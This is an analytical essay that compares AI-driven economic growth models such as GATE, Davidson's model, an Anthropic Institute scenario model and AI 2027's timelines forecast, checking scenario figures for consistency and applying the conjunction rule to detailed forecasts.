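GATE resembles a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, when he worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson's model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. It adds economic feedback to Cotra's earlier estimate of the computing power needed to train transformative AI. In the model, useful AI attracts investment, which buys more computing power and leads to better AI.

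AI also takes over part of the research into chips and algorithms, which speeds up each turn of the loop. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would require a training run of 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He gave about even odds that going from 20% to 100% automation would take less than three years, and the GDP path followed from this capability forecast.

Korinek and colleagues group Davidson's model, GATE and *AI 2027* together as work on how AI might accelerate growth once it matches people in all areas. Their own most extreme scenario belongs in this group and is well above the forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023.

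### GATE's default run

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's announcement of the model, reports that investment in computing power may exceed 10% of world GDP, roughly 50 times its level at the time. In the model, computing power grows enough to automate most tasks within two decades, even on conservative assumptions. During the years of automation, world GDP grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3%, or 6% to 60% a year.

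The default settings produce about 23% world growth in 2027. The planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. This is sensible for someone who knows that enough computing power will eventually automate all work. Each year of delay means losing an enormous amount of future consumption, so the planner starts building long before AI produces much of value.

Users can reduce the planner's early investment with two optional settings. One has the planner consider several possible futures, including some where automation stalls partway, and learn which is true as AI improves. The other lowers the apparent return on research to reflect that companies in a real market can't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Edelman's rule, which ties investment to current revenue, departs from the planner much more than either setting does.

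### What economists made of it

Soon after the model's release, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin reviewed it in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Each put the chance of world growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed either estimate. Benzell pointed out that the figure is an average over the whole world economy, so it includes people who mine ore by hand in sub-Saharan Africa and cleaners in India. He thought growth that high would be easiest to reach if much of the economy were destroyed in 2026 and then rebuilt.

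Benzell also tried to construct a case in which the forecast came true. AI that could do any non-physical task would have to arrive almost at once and take over all the work that people can do remotely, perhaps a quarter of the total. The price index suggests a less strict requirement. At σ = 0.5, making just 10% of tasks free raises output by 23% if everyone who used to do those tasks has already found equally productive work elsewhere, but by only 11% if none of them moves. GATE's default setting moves workers instantly and at no cost, and its only alternative is that they never work again. The economists' objection is strongest here, because a two-year forecast depends on how long such moves take.

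Benzell and Fradkin also could find no justification for the shape of the curve linking effective compute to automation, or for the starting assumption that AI had already automated 10% of tasks. One setting controls how wide a range of effective compute automation is spread over. When Fradkin lowered it from 55% to 40%, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028, and he thought nobody had any idea what this number should be. Benzell then raised the training requirement from the default of 10³⁶ operations to 10⁴¹, the highest value the website accepts, and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He thought a useful planning tool should at least allow for a future in which growth doesn't take off.

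Some of their criticisms suggest that GATE underestimates the gains from AI. In the model, AI never invents anything outside its own field, so a fully automated economy still uses today's factories and machines with today's efficiency. GATE also leaves out savings that don't come from automating jobs. Fradkin gave the example of a warehouse that saves money by using AI to decide when to run its heating and cooling.

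Epoch AI had acknowledged many of these problems before the podcast appeared. In its announcement, it called the immediate 20% investment share unrealistic and attributed it partly to the assumption that AI without a body can replace people in every task, when many tasks would need robots. It advised users to treat the results as a qualitative description of how AI and the economy might interact, not as precise predictions. The 23% is therefore not Epoch AI's forecast for 2027, and Fradkin noted that people at Epoch expected the acceleration much later.

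This defence is fair, but if nobody should believe the default GDP figure for 2027, it is hard to see why the figure for 2035 deserves more trust, since the same equations and settings produce both. Fradkin thought the model was most useful for helping technologists and economists understand each other, because each side can now see the other's assumptions. Benzell liked the direction of the work but didn't think it was a practical planning tool yet.

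### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

The Anthropic Institute's model, published in September 2026, covers only the United States and ends at the start of 2030. Korinek and colleagues assume three paths for AI capability, rather than predicting one, and calculate what each would do to GDP, wages and jobs. They call the scenarios modest, substantial and extreme, and don't assign probabilities to them.

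Three inputs matter most: *m*, the share of the economy's work that AI could affect; *d*, the share of that work that people or firms do with AI; and *a*, the productivity gain on each piece of work done with AI, measured in logarithms. All three scenarios start from the same measurements of AI use, which put *m* at 14% and *d* at 10% in mid-2026, so AI was used in about 1.4% of the economy's work. From there, *m* and *d* follow S-shaped curves to different 2030 values in each scenario, and *a* follows a straight line.

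The table shows *m* × *d* for each year, calculated from these curves, and the resulting GDP. The GDP figures for January 2029 are worked back from the 2030 level using the growth rate over the year leading up to it.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
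| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Real GDP, January 2029 (2024 = 100) | 112 | 116 | 128 |
| Real GDP, January 2030 (2024 = 100) | 115 | 122 | 149 |
| GDP growth, year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, January 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy in this model grows by 2% a year and reaches 113 in January 2030. In Anthropic's summary, US GDP in 2030 is $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion or $44.4 trillion in the three scenarios, at 2025 prices. The growth rates assume continuous compounding, so a rate of 15.4% makes GDP 16.6% larger after a year, which accounts for Anthropic's 4.5-year doubling time. Growth in the extreme scenario reaches that rate only at the end, and averages about 7.5% a year from mid-2026 to January 2029.

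In the substantial scenario, labour receives 60% of income, AI could affect 30% of work, people use it for 40% of that work, and the gain where they use it is 0.45. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, so productivity rises by about 3%. GDP rises further, to 8.3% above the path without AI, because automation makes capital more profitable and investors supply 14% more of it. Capital earns about 40% of income, so the extra capital adds more than 5% to output.

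More than half of the GDP gain thus comes from investors' response, and the paper has little evidence on how strong that response will be. The published result is that GDP in the extreme scenario is 32% higher than without AI, assuming that the capital stock grows by 3% for each 1% rise in the return before depreciation. The same AI would raise GDP by 21% if the capital stock grew by only 1% for each 1% rise, and by 43% if investors supplied any amount of capital at an unchanged return.

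Wages could also fall or rise by different amounts depending on factors other than AI's capabilities, such as workers' occupations and how quickly pay adjusts to the market. In the extreme scenario, pay in management, professional, sales and office jobs is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and 18% of those workers are unemployed. Pay in other occupations is 34% higher because their work has become relatively scarce. If wages adjusted immediately, pay in the first group would fall by 42%, few of those workers would be unemployed, and GDP would be 37% higher instead of 32%.

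Readers can also enter their own assumptions on a website. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and converted their answers into inputs. The median result was 5.3% GDP growth, close to the substantial scenario, although respondents gave no GDP figure themselves. The wording of a question can easily change an input. Respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and the median respondent expected AI to manage six of them by 2030. Korinek and colleagues converted this to 71% of knowledge work. But when people in those occupations were asked how much of their own working time AI could cover by 2030, the median answer was 27%.

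### Why research adds so little

Faster research is the main cause of events in *AI 2027*, but Korinek and colleagues find that it has almost no effect on the economy by 2030. In the extreme scenario, it makes the stock of useful ideas in 2030 only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI.

This is because society spends a fixed share of GDP on research in the model, so if AI makes GDP 5% larger, the research budget is also 5% larger. At most, that makes ideas grow 5% faster, which would raise yearly productivity growth from 1.00% to 1.05%. Ideas also become harder to find, so on the paper's estimate, a lasting 1% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only 0.35%, and most of that takes decades. The largest increase in research in any of the three scenarios is about 32%, and it occurs only at the end of the modeled period.

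The model also leaves out the feedback that would drive an intelligence explosion. New ideas make people more productive but never enable AI to do more tasks, because the paths of *m*, *d* and *a* are fixed in advance. The paper says that any gains from AI improving itself are built into *a*, and Anthropic says that the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. The scenario therefore assumes something like an intelligence explosion, and the model calculates its effect on the economy by 2030 but not its likelihood. More than one economist who reviewed the draft thought it might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technological progress, and the paper says its estimate is probably a lower bound.

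GATE gives research a larger role, because research on chips and algorithms leads to more automation, and the extra output funds more research. But money is the only input to this research, so AI never does any of it. *GATE* explains that if AI could improve technology in general, growth would accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner's calculation would no longer work. The model would then need physical limits on energy, heat and raw materials. Davidson's model comes closest to the process in *AI 2027*, because its AI takes over research tasks directly.

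### Growth and investment so far

World and US growth have both stayed within their usual ranges. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3% in 2025, and official figures show that the US economy grew by a little over 2%. Forecasts for 2026 were similar, including the Penn Wharton Budget Model's 2.2% for the United States. The fastest US growth during the dot-com boom was 4.7%, in 1999. In the substantial scenario, growth would exceed that rate by January 2030.

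AI investment is well below GATE's default path. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, not all of it for AI, and told investors to expect well over $600 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is around 0.6% of world output. GATE's planner would have spent about 30 times as much. Actual investment has grown very quickly, but companies, unlike the planner, have to raise the money from investors who don't know how AI will turn out.

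Estimates of AI's contribution to growth vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, put the contribution of AI investment for the whole year at close to zero. Much of the equipment is imported, and imports don't count as US production, so a data centre full of Taiwanese chips adds far less to GDP than it costs.

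Both estimates are about building data centres, while the models are mainly about the work AI does once the centres are running. Anthropic notes that several reviewers wanted it to be clearer that the model leaves out the boost to demand from this construction. A construction boom in 2026 is therefore not evidence for the extreme scenario. The mid-2026 inputs imply a much smaller effect from the use of AI. With *a* at 0.35, the same multiplication as before gives 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.003, a total productivity gain of about 0.3% since 2024, which ordinary revisions to the GDP figures could hide.

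We can't yet tell from GDP which of the three scenarios is closest, because almost all the differences in GDP between them appear after 2027. The inputs should diverge earlier, and some are already measured regularly. A US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. By January 2028, AI should be involved in about 2% of work in the modest scenario and more than 7% in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues think the data may become clear within a year or two.

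### How older inputs turned out

Cotra's forecast dates from 2020 and Davidson's model from 2023, so some of their inputs can be checked against what has happened since. Both depend on how much companies spend on training, how much computing a dollar buys, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed. Spending and hardware prices have been fairly close to what the two forecasters assumed, but they badly underestimated algorithmic progress.

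Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for training every two to three years. The studies that *GATE* cites, on image and language models, found halving times of 9 to 16 months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computing needed by a factor of 4, halving every 16 months by a factor of about 13, and halving every 9 months by a factor of about 100. Since effective compute is the product of the three inputs, an error in one of them makes the total wrong by the same factor. If the 9-month rate is right, Cotra's assumption would leave effective compute 25 times too low after five years, even if the other two inputs were exactly right. If effective compute triples every year, that would put the forecast about three years behind.

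Correcting this input would not have improved the GDP forecasts so far, because faster algorithms bring automation forward in a model like GATE, and its growth figures for the mid-2020s were already far too high. A modeller who had matched 2025 growth by assuming slow algorithmic progress would have got the GDP figure right for the wrong reason, and would have predicted each new AI capability later than it arrived.

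## Whether the figures in a scenario agree with one another

An economic model's figures agree with one another because the same equations produce all of them. A scenario writer has no such equations, and one who extends a trend to get revenue, guesses unemployment and picks a round number for GDP growth can easily end up with three figures that can't all be true.

Readers can test a scenario's figures for consistency in four ways. They can check whether the parts add up to the totals. They can compare the scenario with physical limits, such as the supply of chips, power and factories. They can ask whether the stated causes would produce the stated effects, for example whether the amount of automation would produce the growth. And they can look at whether people in the scenario invest as if they believed its figures. The first test needs almost no outside assumptions, so a failure there is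 conclusive. The other three need assumptions that the scenario's writer may not share.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* is a good scenario to practise on because Dean put a lot of numbers into it and didn't spend weeks polishing them.

### Adding up the parts

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job, and the labour force is only part of the population. The employed share of the population is therefore participation × (1 − unemployment), but Dean subtracts the unemployment rate from the participation rate.

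| Year | Participation | Unemployment | Employed share in the story | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 62% | 4% | 58% | 59.5% |
| 2028 | 60% | 5% | 55% | 57% |
| 2032 | 55% | 10% | 45% | 49.5% |

The error grows with unemployment. By 2032 it is 4.5 percentage points, or roughly 12 million Americans, and the share of working-age people with a job has fallen 10 points since 2025 instead of 13. The story's figure of "only 45%" of working-age people with a job is one of its more striking, and it is wrong even if Dean is right about both participation and unemployment.

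Dean's revenue total is harder to judge. In late 2032, AI revenue passes $10 trillion a year. Two or three consumer companies earn about $1.2 trillion each, one or two business suppliers earn about $2 trillion each, and robot subscriptions bring in hundreds of billions. Together, these come to between $4.6 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Other firms could supply the rest, but they would need to earn at least $1.5 trillion in a story where a few winners dominate. Dean guesses that the chipmaker Nvidia will be one of those winners. Including its sales might close the gap, but it sells mainly to other AI companies, so a comparison with GDP would then count some of the same dollars twice. Because the company figures describe typical firms, the shortfall is a reason to doubt the total but doesn't prove it wrong.

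The figures for business customers are a bigger problem. Dean gives each large supplier 500 million users and says this is about 20% of the world's white-collar workers, which implies 2.5 billion white-collar workers in a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. About a quarter of all workers are in farming and nearly another quarter in industry, so the true number of white-collar workers is probably closer to 1 billion. In that case, either each supplier has signed up half of them, or it has signed up 20%, which is 200 million users, and earns $0.8 trillion.

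Some of the slips are trivial. Dean calls a rise in cybercrime losses from $16 billion to $100 billion almost tenfold, but it is about sixfold. He writes that China "almost" has more robots than the United States has people, but he gives China 200 million robots, and the US population is about 340 million. China ends up with 95% of the galaxies in the summary and 90% in the story.

Many of the figures agree with one another. World GDP of $180 trillion in 2032, after eight years of 6% growth, implies about $113 trillion in 2024, which is close to the real figure. The time horizons match the stated doubling times to within a few weeks. China's chip output is half the West's in early 2031 and then grows eightfold while the West's grows fourfold, so it catches up in early 2034, which fits the scenario's plot.

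### Chips, power and robots

At the start of 2033, Dean's leading AI company has computing power equal to 400 million H100s. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including the server and cooling, so 400 million would need 560 gigawatts, more than the average electricity use of the United States. But the company would be using newer chips by then, and if those do ten times as much work per watt, it needs 56 gigawatts. That is enormous but not absurd for a company with data centres around the world.

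The chips would also cost $12 trillion at today's price of around $30,000 per H100, which is more than the whole industry's revenue for a year. In Dean's scenario, the price of equivalent computing power falls to $2,500 for US companies by 2034, which would reduce the total to $1 trillion. The number of chips is believable only if prices and efficiency keep improving quickly. His training figure doesn't depend on those improvements. He has 100 million H100-equivalents performing 10²⁹ operations a month, which is right if they run at about 40% of their maximum speed, a normal rate for training.

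One reader of the scenario thought Dean overstated the importance of China's lead in electricity. In their example, a chip costs $20,000 and uses a kilowatt. Running it almost around the clock in Texas would take 5 kilowatts of solar panels, at about $500, and 18 kilowatt-hours of batteries, at $3,600. Power would add about a fifth to the price of the chip, and a company that wanted the chip would pay that. Another reader accepted the arithmetic but replied that the United States often stops people from building power plants where they are needed. The first reader's argument also weakens as chips get cheaper. If the same computing power cost $2,500, the panels and batteries would cost more than the chip unless the chip also used much less electricity.

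The growth in robots comes closer to physical limits. In late 2029, San Francisco has about 10,000 household robots and China has about 100,000. By early 2032, Chinese homes have 20 million, a 200-fold increase in about two and a half years, or a doubling every four months. China's factories are by then making 100 million robots of all kinds a year, up from about 300,000 in 2024. This may not be impossible, since each robot costs only $2,000 and the world already makes more than a billion phones a year. But a factory takes a year or more to build, so manufacturers would have to start on most of this capacity while household robots were still rare.

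### Half the work and 6% growth

In Dean's scenario for 2032, AI does around half of the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, and the world economy has grown by 6% a year. To compare the two figures, a reader has to assume how much cheaper AI makes the work. Dean says AI does its tasks about ten times more cheaply in 2028. He gives no figure for 2032, so the calculation below uses the 2028 figure.

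It also uses the price index from Korinek and colleagues' model, with their elasticity of 0.5. If half of all spending goes on tasks that become ten times cheaper, the index falls to (0.5 × 0.1^0.5 + 0.5)² = 0.43, so output is 2.3 times what it would have been without AI. Adding ordinary growth of 3% a year gives average growth of 14% a year from 2024 to 2032. The table repeats the calculation with less generous assumptions.

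| What AI makes ten times cheaper | Elasticity | Output in 2032 compared with no AI | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the whole economy | 0.5 | 2.3 times | 14% |
| Half of the whole economy | 0 | 1.8 times | 11% |
| Half of labour only (30% of the economy) | 0.5 | 1.6 times | 9% |
| Half of labour only (30% of the economy) | 0 | 1.4 times | 7% |
| *Dean's stated growth* | – | 1.26 times | 6% |

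Every version gives growth of more than 6%. With a smaller cost saving, growth is only a little lower. If AI companies earn $10 trillion for doing half the work of a $110 trillion economy, that work has become about 5.5 times cheaper, and the growth rate in the top row falls from 14% to 12%. Under the assumptions in that row, 6% growth would fit an AI that does about 16% of the work.

The timing makes the conflict worse. AI's share of the work rises from 10% in 2028 to 50% in 2032, so most of the extra growth would come in those four years. For the top row to be right, the world economy would have to grow by more than 20% a year during that time.

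Dean could defend the 6% in two ways. The formula assumes that people who lose their jobs to AI find equally productive work, and in his story some don't. But US employment falls by only a sixth while AI takes over half the tasks, so most of the displaced workers must be producing something. He may also have had mainly American office work in mind, in which case AI would do much less than half of the world's work. This is probably the easiest way to keep the 6%, though he would have to change the automation figure for the world as a whole.

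### What investors in the story seem to believe

In late 2031, Dean's four winning companies are worth $60 trillion and earn about $2 trillion a year, so investors are paying about 30 times earnings. (Dean gives 35, which could be an average across the four companies.) AI revenue in the scenario is growing by nearly 80% a year at that point. If the companies' profits grow as fast, they will reach about $3.6 trillion a year later, so the shares cost only 17 times the next year's earnings. In late 2025, investors were paying about 22 times the next year's earnings for the average large US company. Investors in the scenario therefore pay less per dollar of next year's profit for the most successful companies in history than real investors paid for an average large company.

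Investors in Dean's scenario might expect heavy taxes or a crash. It seems more likely that Dean chose a price that looked reasonable by today's standards and didn't ask what investors would pay after watching revenue grow tenfold in three or four years. In *AI 2027*, investors value OpenBrain at $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026, or 45 times its annualised revenue, compared with roughly 11 times for Dean's four companies.

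People in a scenario can be wrong about the future, provided the writer intends it. Dean's gas turbine makers plan two or three years ahead and keep underestimating demand from AI, which helps explain why American power runs short. GATE's planner has the opposite problem, because it foresees what AI will do and immediately spends a fifth of world output on it. A scenario needs people between these extremes, whose beliefs change as evidence builds up. This is probably the hardest check to pass, because people in the scenario also react to each new revenue or capability figure. Changing one year's figures can therefore change how much everyone invests the next year.

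### Growing 200-fold in a decade

The AI Futures Project published a much bigger growth figure with *AI 2040: Plan A*. A reader of the announcement pointed out that a footnote gave world GDP growth during the 2030s as "roughly 200x orders of magnitude", which would mean multiplying GDP by a 1 followed by 200 zeros. The intended figure is surely 200-fold.

A 200-fold increase over ten years means average growth of about 70% a year, since 200^(1/10) is about 1.70. The plan's limit of one doubling a year would allow a 1,024-fold increase, so the total fits. But the boom starts late, so growth in the later years must be faster than the average. If the world economy grows by 5% in 2030, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2032 (Hamamoto's figure for the United States), it must then grow by about 95% a year for the next seven years, just within the limit.

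The dividend is also consistent with the output path just described. Paying $1 million to each of about 270 million American adults in 2035 would cost $270 trillion. That is nine times the output of the United States in 2025, but 15% of the world output of about $1,800 trillion that the path implies by the end of 2035.

The 200-fold growth in output is harder to reconcile with energy supply. The world uses about 20 terawatts, so it would need 4,000 if energy use grew in step with output. Solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 70% of the Earth's land to supply that. Energy use per unit of output would therefore have to fall a great deal, and even a tenfold fall would leave an area of panels slightly larger than the United States to be built within about a decade. The growth figure could still be right, because much of the new output could be software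 and other cognitive work that needs little energy, or the power could come from elsewhere. But it depends heavily on what kinds of goods make up the total.

### The curve that *AI 2027* drew wrongly

Large projects also find it harder to keep figures consistent because different people produce them at different times. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described this in *50*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026). The team did most of the compute forecast early and used its numbers in the story. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some milestones, but mainly explained the team's reasoning behind the existing story.

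One result was a graph of METR's time horizon, which the team published with the scenario to show why it expected a "superhuman coder" in early 2027. This is an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The team drew the curve separately from the timelines model, though it looked like the model's output. On the curve, each doubling of the time horizon took 15% less time than the one before, compared with 10% in the model. The team chose 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at about the right date. The higher figure was a rough substitute for the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which the model calculated separately. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with a real run of the model, but ran out of time before publication.

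The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, spent several weeks asking the team about the graph. Lifland then ran the model many times and picked out the runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does. The published curve was barely within the range of those runs. Lifland agreed that the curve didn't represent the model, and the team apologised.

The mistake greatly affected how accurate the scenario appeared. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that METR's 80% time horizon grew in 2025 at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. Progress was therefore a third slower than forecast or slightly faster, depending on which version of the forecast the grader uses. Both curves reach the same milestone at about the same time,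 but the model's curve rises more slowly at first and speeds up more later.

The 1.04 figure is the fairer comparison with the team's modelling, and 0.66 with what most readers saw. Neither is much evidence about 2027, because Lifland selected the group containing the central run to match the story's date, and because a slow start followed by a sharp acceleration looks much like steady growth in the first year.

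### titotal's criticism of the timelines model

The graph was a small part of titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), which mainly criticises the model itself. In the simpler of the model's two versions, Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and estimates when it will reach the level needed for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic put that level at 1.5 months of work and Lifland at 10 years, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real ones.

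Each gave a probability of 40–45% to "superexponential" growth, in which every doubling takes 10% less time than the last. titotal wrote this out as an equation:

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − α*t*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where *H*₀ is the starting horizon, *T*₀ the first doubling time and α the 10% reduction. The horizon becomes infinite when *t* = *T*₀/α, which is 45 months after the start.

The starting horizon doesn't affect that date, and the target hardly matters either. Before any allowance for AI speeding up research, the curve reaches Jurkovic's target of 1.5 months of work after about 29 months. It reaches Lifland's target of 10 years of work, 80 times as long, less than 8 months later. Ordinary exponential growth would take more than two years to cover the same gap. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation still gave mid-2026 as the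 most likely date for a superhuman coder, although the median moved to 2035. The original version also treated the 10% figure as certain, though it was one of the most important numbers in the model.

titotal's best test of consistency was to run the model backwards. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI tools were already speeding up research slightly, and that the speed-up would grow steadily until the arrival of a superhuman coder. titotal followed the same formula back to 2022 and found that AI progress in 2025 would have to be about 66% faster than it was then. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same document, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster.

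In December 2025 the team reported a coding error that explains much of this conflict. They had intended exponential growth only in the extra speed due to AI, but the code applied it to the total speed. For a multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5, the halfway value should be 1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^0.5 = 1.87, but the code gave 1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^0.5 = 3.06. Further back in time, the intended formula approaches 1, meaning no help from AI, while the faulty one falls towards zero, which would mean that researchers made almost no progress before AI tools existed. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error shifted the model's median date by about nine months.

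The preferred version of the model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the date when AI masters RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The write-up fits a curve to past scores, which puts that date in 2026. But the simulation uses dates the forecasters chose, and titotal did not find the fitted curve in the code. The model also uses a three-month doubling time for the time horizon at a stage when its own figures, with superexponential growth, imply about 1.2 months.

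titotal ended with six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, if the modeller had a plausible reason to ignore some of it. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never. titotal also compared one of the six with a superexponential curve fitted to the same data. Each had three adjustable numbers and they fitted almost equally well, yet by 2030 the superexponential curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

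### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed to correct the graph, to explain that even their "exponential" case speeds up once AI helps with research, and to drop an argument for superexponential growth that actually counted against it. They also accepted that the model might be better without RE-Bench. But they defended choosing the dates by judgement. When titotal estimated the highest possible RE-Bench score from the data, the result was about 0.5, which they thought made no sense to use because reference solutions already scored 1.0.

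Their main defence was that nobody has enough data to forecast such AI by extrapolation alone. Leaving an important factor out of a model because it is hard to measure amounts to assuming it has no effect. They considered theirs the least bad model available and invited critics to build a better one. They also thought superexponential growth was plausible, especially at long horizons, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks feels much easier than going from one day to ten. titotal answered that, on the curve, AI goes from 1,000 to 10,000 years of work in about five weeks, with hardly any new computing power or data to explain it.

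*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* called titotal's critique useful but in places too strict about matching past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended using imperfect models to make decisions. Its author had earlier set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero for reasons similar to titotal's.

Lifland and Kokotajlo are right that judgement is unavoidable here, but that doesn't justify a model whose numbers contradict each other. The most convincing parts of titotal's criticism don't depend on a rival view of AI. The backward run, the unused curve and the mismatched doubling times are faults whether superhuman coders arrive in 2027 or 2060. The argument about the shape of the curve is much less settled, because a few years of data aren't enough to resolve it.

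Lifland and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, then edited their reply to say that it might. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows Lifland's median for human-level AI moving from 2031 to 2033 by July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. New evidence can have as large an effect. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, after METR revised its test and the team added results from new AI models.

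### Consistent and wrong

A scenario can pass all four checks and still be false. GATE's accounts balance every year, for example, yet its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027. Many futures are possible, and each could have figures that agree perfectly.

A conflict between two figures is more informative than agreement, because it shows readers that at least one figure is wrong, years before the date arrives. They can't tell which one from the conflict alone, except in simple cases such as Dean's employment share, where the other two figures determine the answer. Experiments are needed to test whether forecasters with more consistent figures also tend to be more accurate.

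Making a scenario's figures agree can make the forecast worse. Dean could reconcile his growth rate with his automation figure by raising growth from 6% to 14%. But if AI does 16% of the world's work in 2032 instead of the half he forecast, the original 6% may have been about right, and the revised scenario would have two wrong figures rather than one.

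## What probability theory says about adding detail

Every event that a writer adds to a scenario is one more thing that can turn out wrong. This follows from the conjunction rule. For two events *A* and *B*,

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*)

The last term is at most 1, so the two events together are never more likely than *A* alone. A forecast that AI will automate coding in 2027 and that China will then steal the leading model can't be more probable than the coding forecast alone. Yet people in experiments often rate a longer story as more likely.

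### Twenty likely steps

Suppose a scenario has 20 steps, and each is 90% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Many events in published scenarios are much less likely than 90%. For example, the *AI 2027* team had to give its fictional AI a specific goal, and Lifland told Filan that, as he recalled, they thought the goal they chose was perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

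The 90% must be a conditional probability. Suppose five developments each have a 50% chance when considered separately, but all five happen if AI progress is fast and none happens if it is slow. Multiplying the five figures gives about 3%, but the true chance of all five is 50%. Scenario writers choose events that lead to one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities makes a well-constructed scenario look less likely than it is.

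A scenario that is almost certainly wrong somewhere can still be right about most things, depending on whether one failure causes others. The table treats the 20 steps first as independent, and then as a chain in which each step can happen only if the one before it did.

| Chance of each step | All 20 happen | At least 18 happen, if unrelated | Average number that happen, if a chain |
|---|---|---|---|
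| 99% | 82% | 99.9% | 18 |
| 95% | 36% | 92% | 12 |
| 90% | 12% | 68% | 8 |
| 80% | 1% | 21% | 4 |

Some steps in *AI 2027* depend on earlier ones and others don't. The forecast of OpenBrain's revenue can still be right if China never steals OpenBrain's model, but most of the later events can't happen on time if AI doesn't automate coding. Later steps are also less certain. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes April 2027, just after OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments then start to consider extreme moves. If ten steps each had a 95% chance of following from the steps before them, and the next ten each had a 60% chance, the chance of all twenty happening would be 0.4%.

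A forecast of a quantity such as GDP has a close to zero chance of being exactly right, with or without a story. Dean's figure of $180 trillion for world GDP in 2032 will certainly be wrong to the nearest dollar, so it should be judged by how far off it is. A forecast that GDP will be above $1 trillion is almost certain to be right, but it isn't useful. The conjunction rule therefore limits only the chance that the whole story comes true, and has no direct bearing on how close the figures are.

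Detail can still make the individual figures worse, because the later ones are conditional on earlier events in the scenario. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone, with 10% growth in 2032, and a 40% chance that they intervene, with 3% growth. A scenario in which governments do nothing will show 10%. A forecast that isn't tied to a scenario can average the two cases to get 7.2%, which will have the smaller squared error on average. The 10% figure does slightly better on absolute error, because it is exactly right 60% of the time. That advantage usually disappears once a scenario depends on several such choices and the combination it assumes is unlikely.

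### Kokotajlo's test

Kokotajlo accepts that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims (Collier 2026, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview in *Asterisk*). He therefore judges a scenario against other scenarios. When he wrote *What 2026 looks like*, his standard was that he knew of no similarly detailed trajectory that seemed clearly more plausible to him. The instructions for the workshop he later ran with Lifland describe an imaginary critic who complains of too many unjustified assumptions. When the writer asks what change would make the story more plausible, apart from removing content, the critic can't think of one.

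Passing this test shows that the scenario is the most likely one the writer can think of at that level of detail. It could still have only a one-in-a-million chance of happening, if every alternative is even less likely. Passing also depends on the writer's beliefs, so someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 and someone who expects AI to stall can both write scenarios that pass.

The exception for removing content is necessary because, by the conjunction rule, removing content never makes a story less likely. The test therefore can't help decide whether a forecaster should write a detailed story in the first place. Kokotajlo's 2021 challenge to his critics had the same limit. He asked anyone who later held the story's errors against him to produce a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a reasonable defence against hindsight, but it excludes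 someone who made only five point forecasts that year, even if all five were closer than Kokotajlo's.

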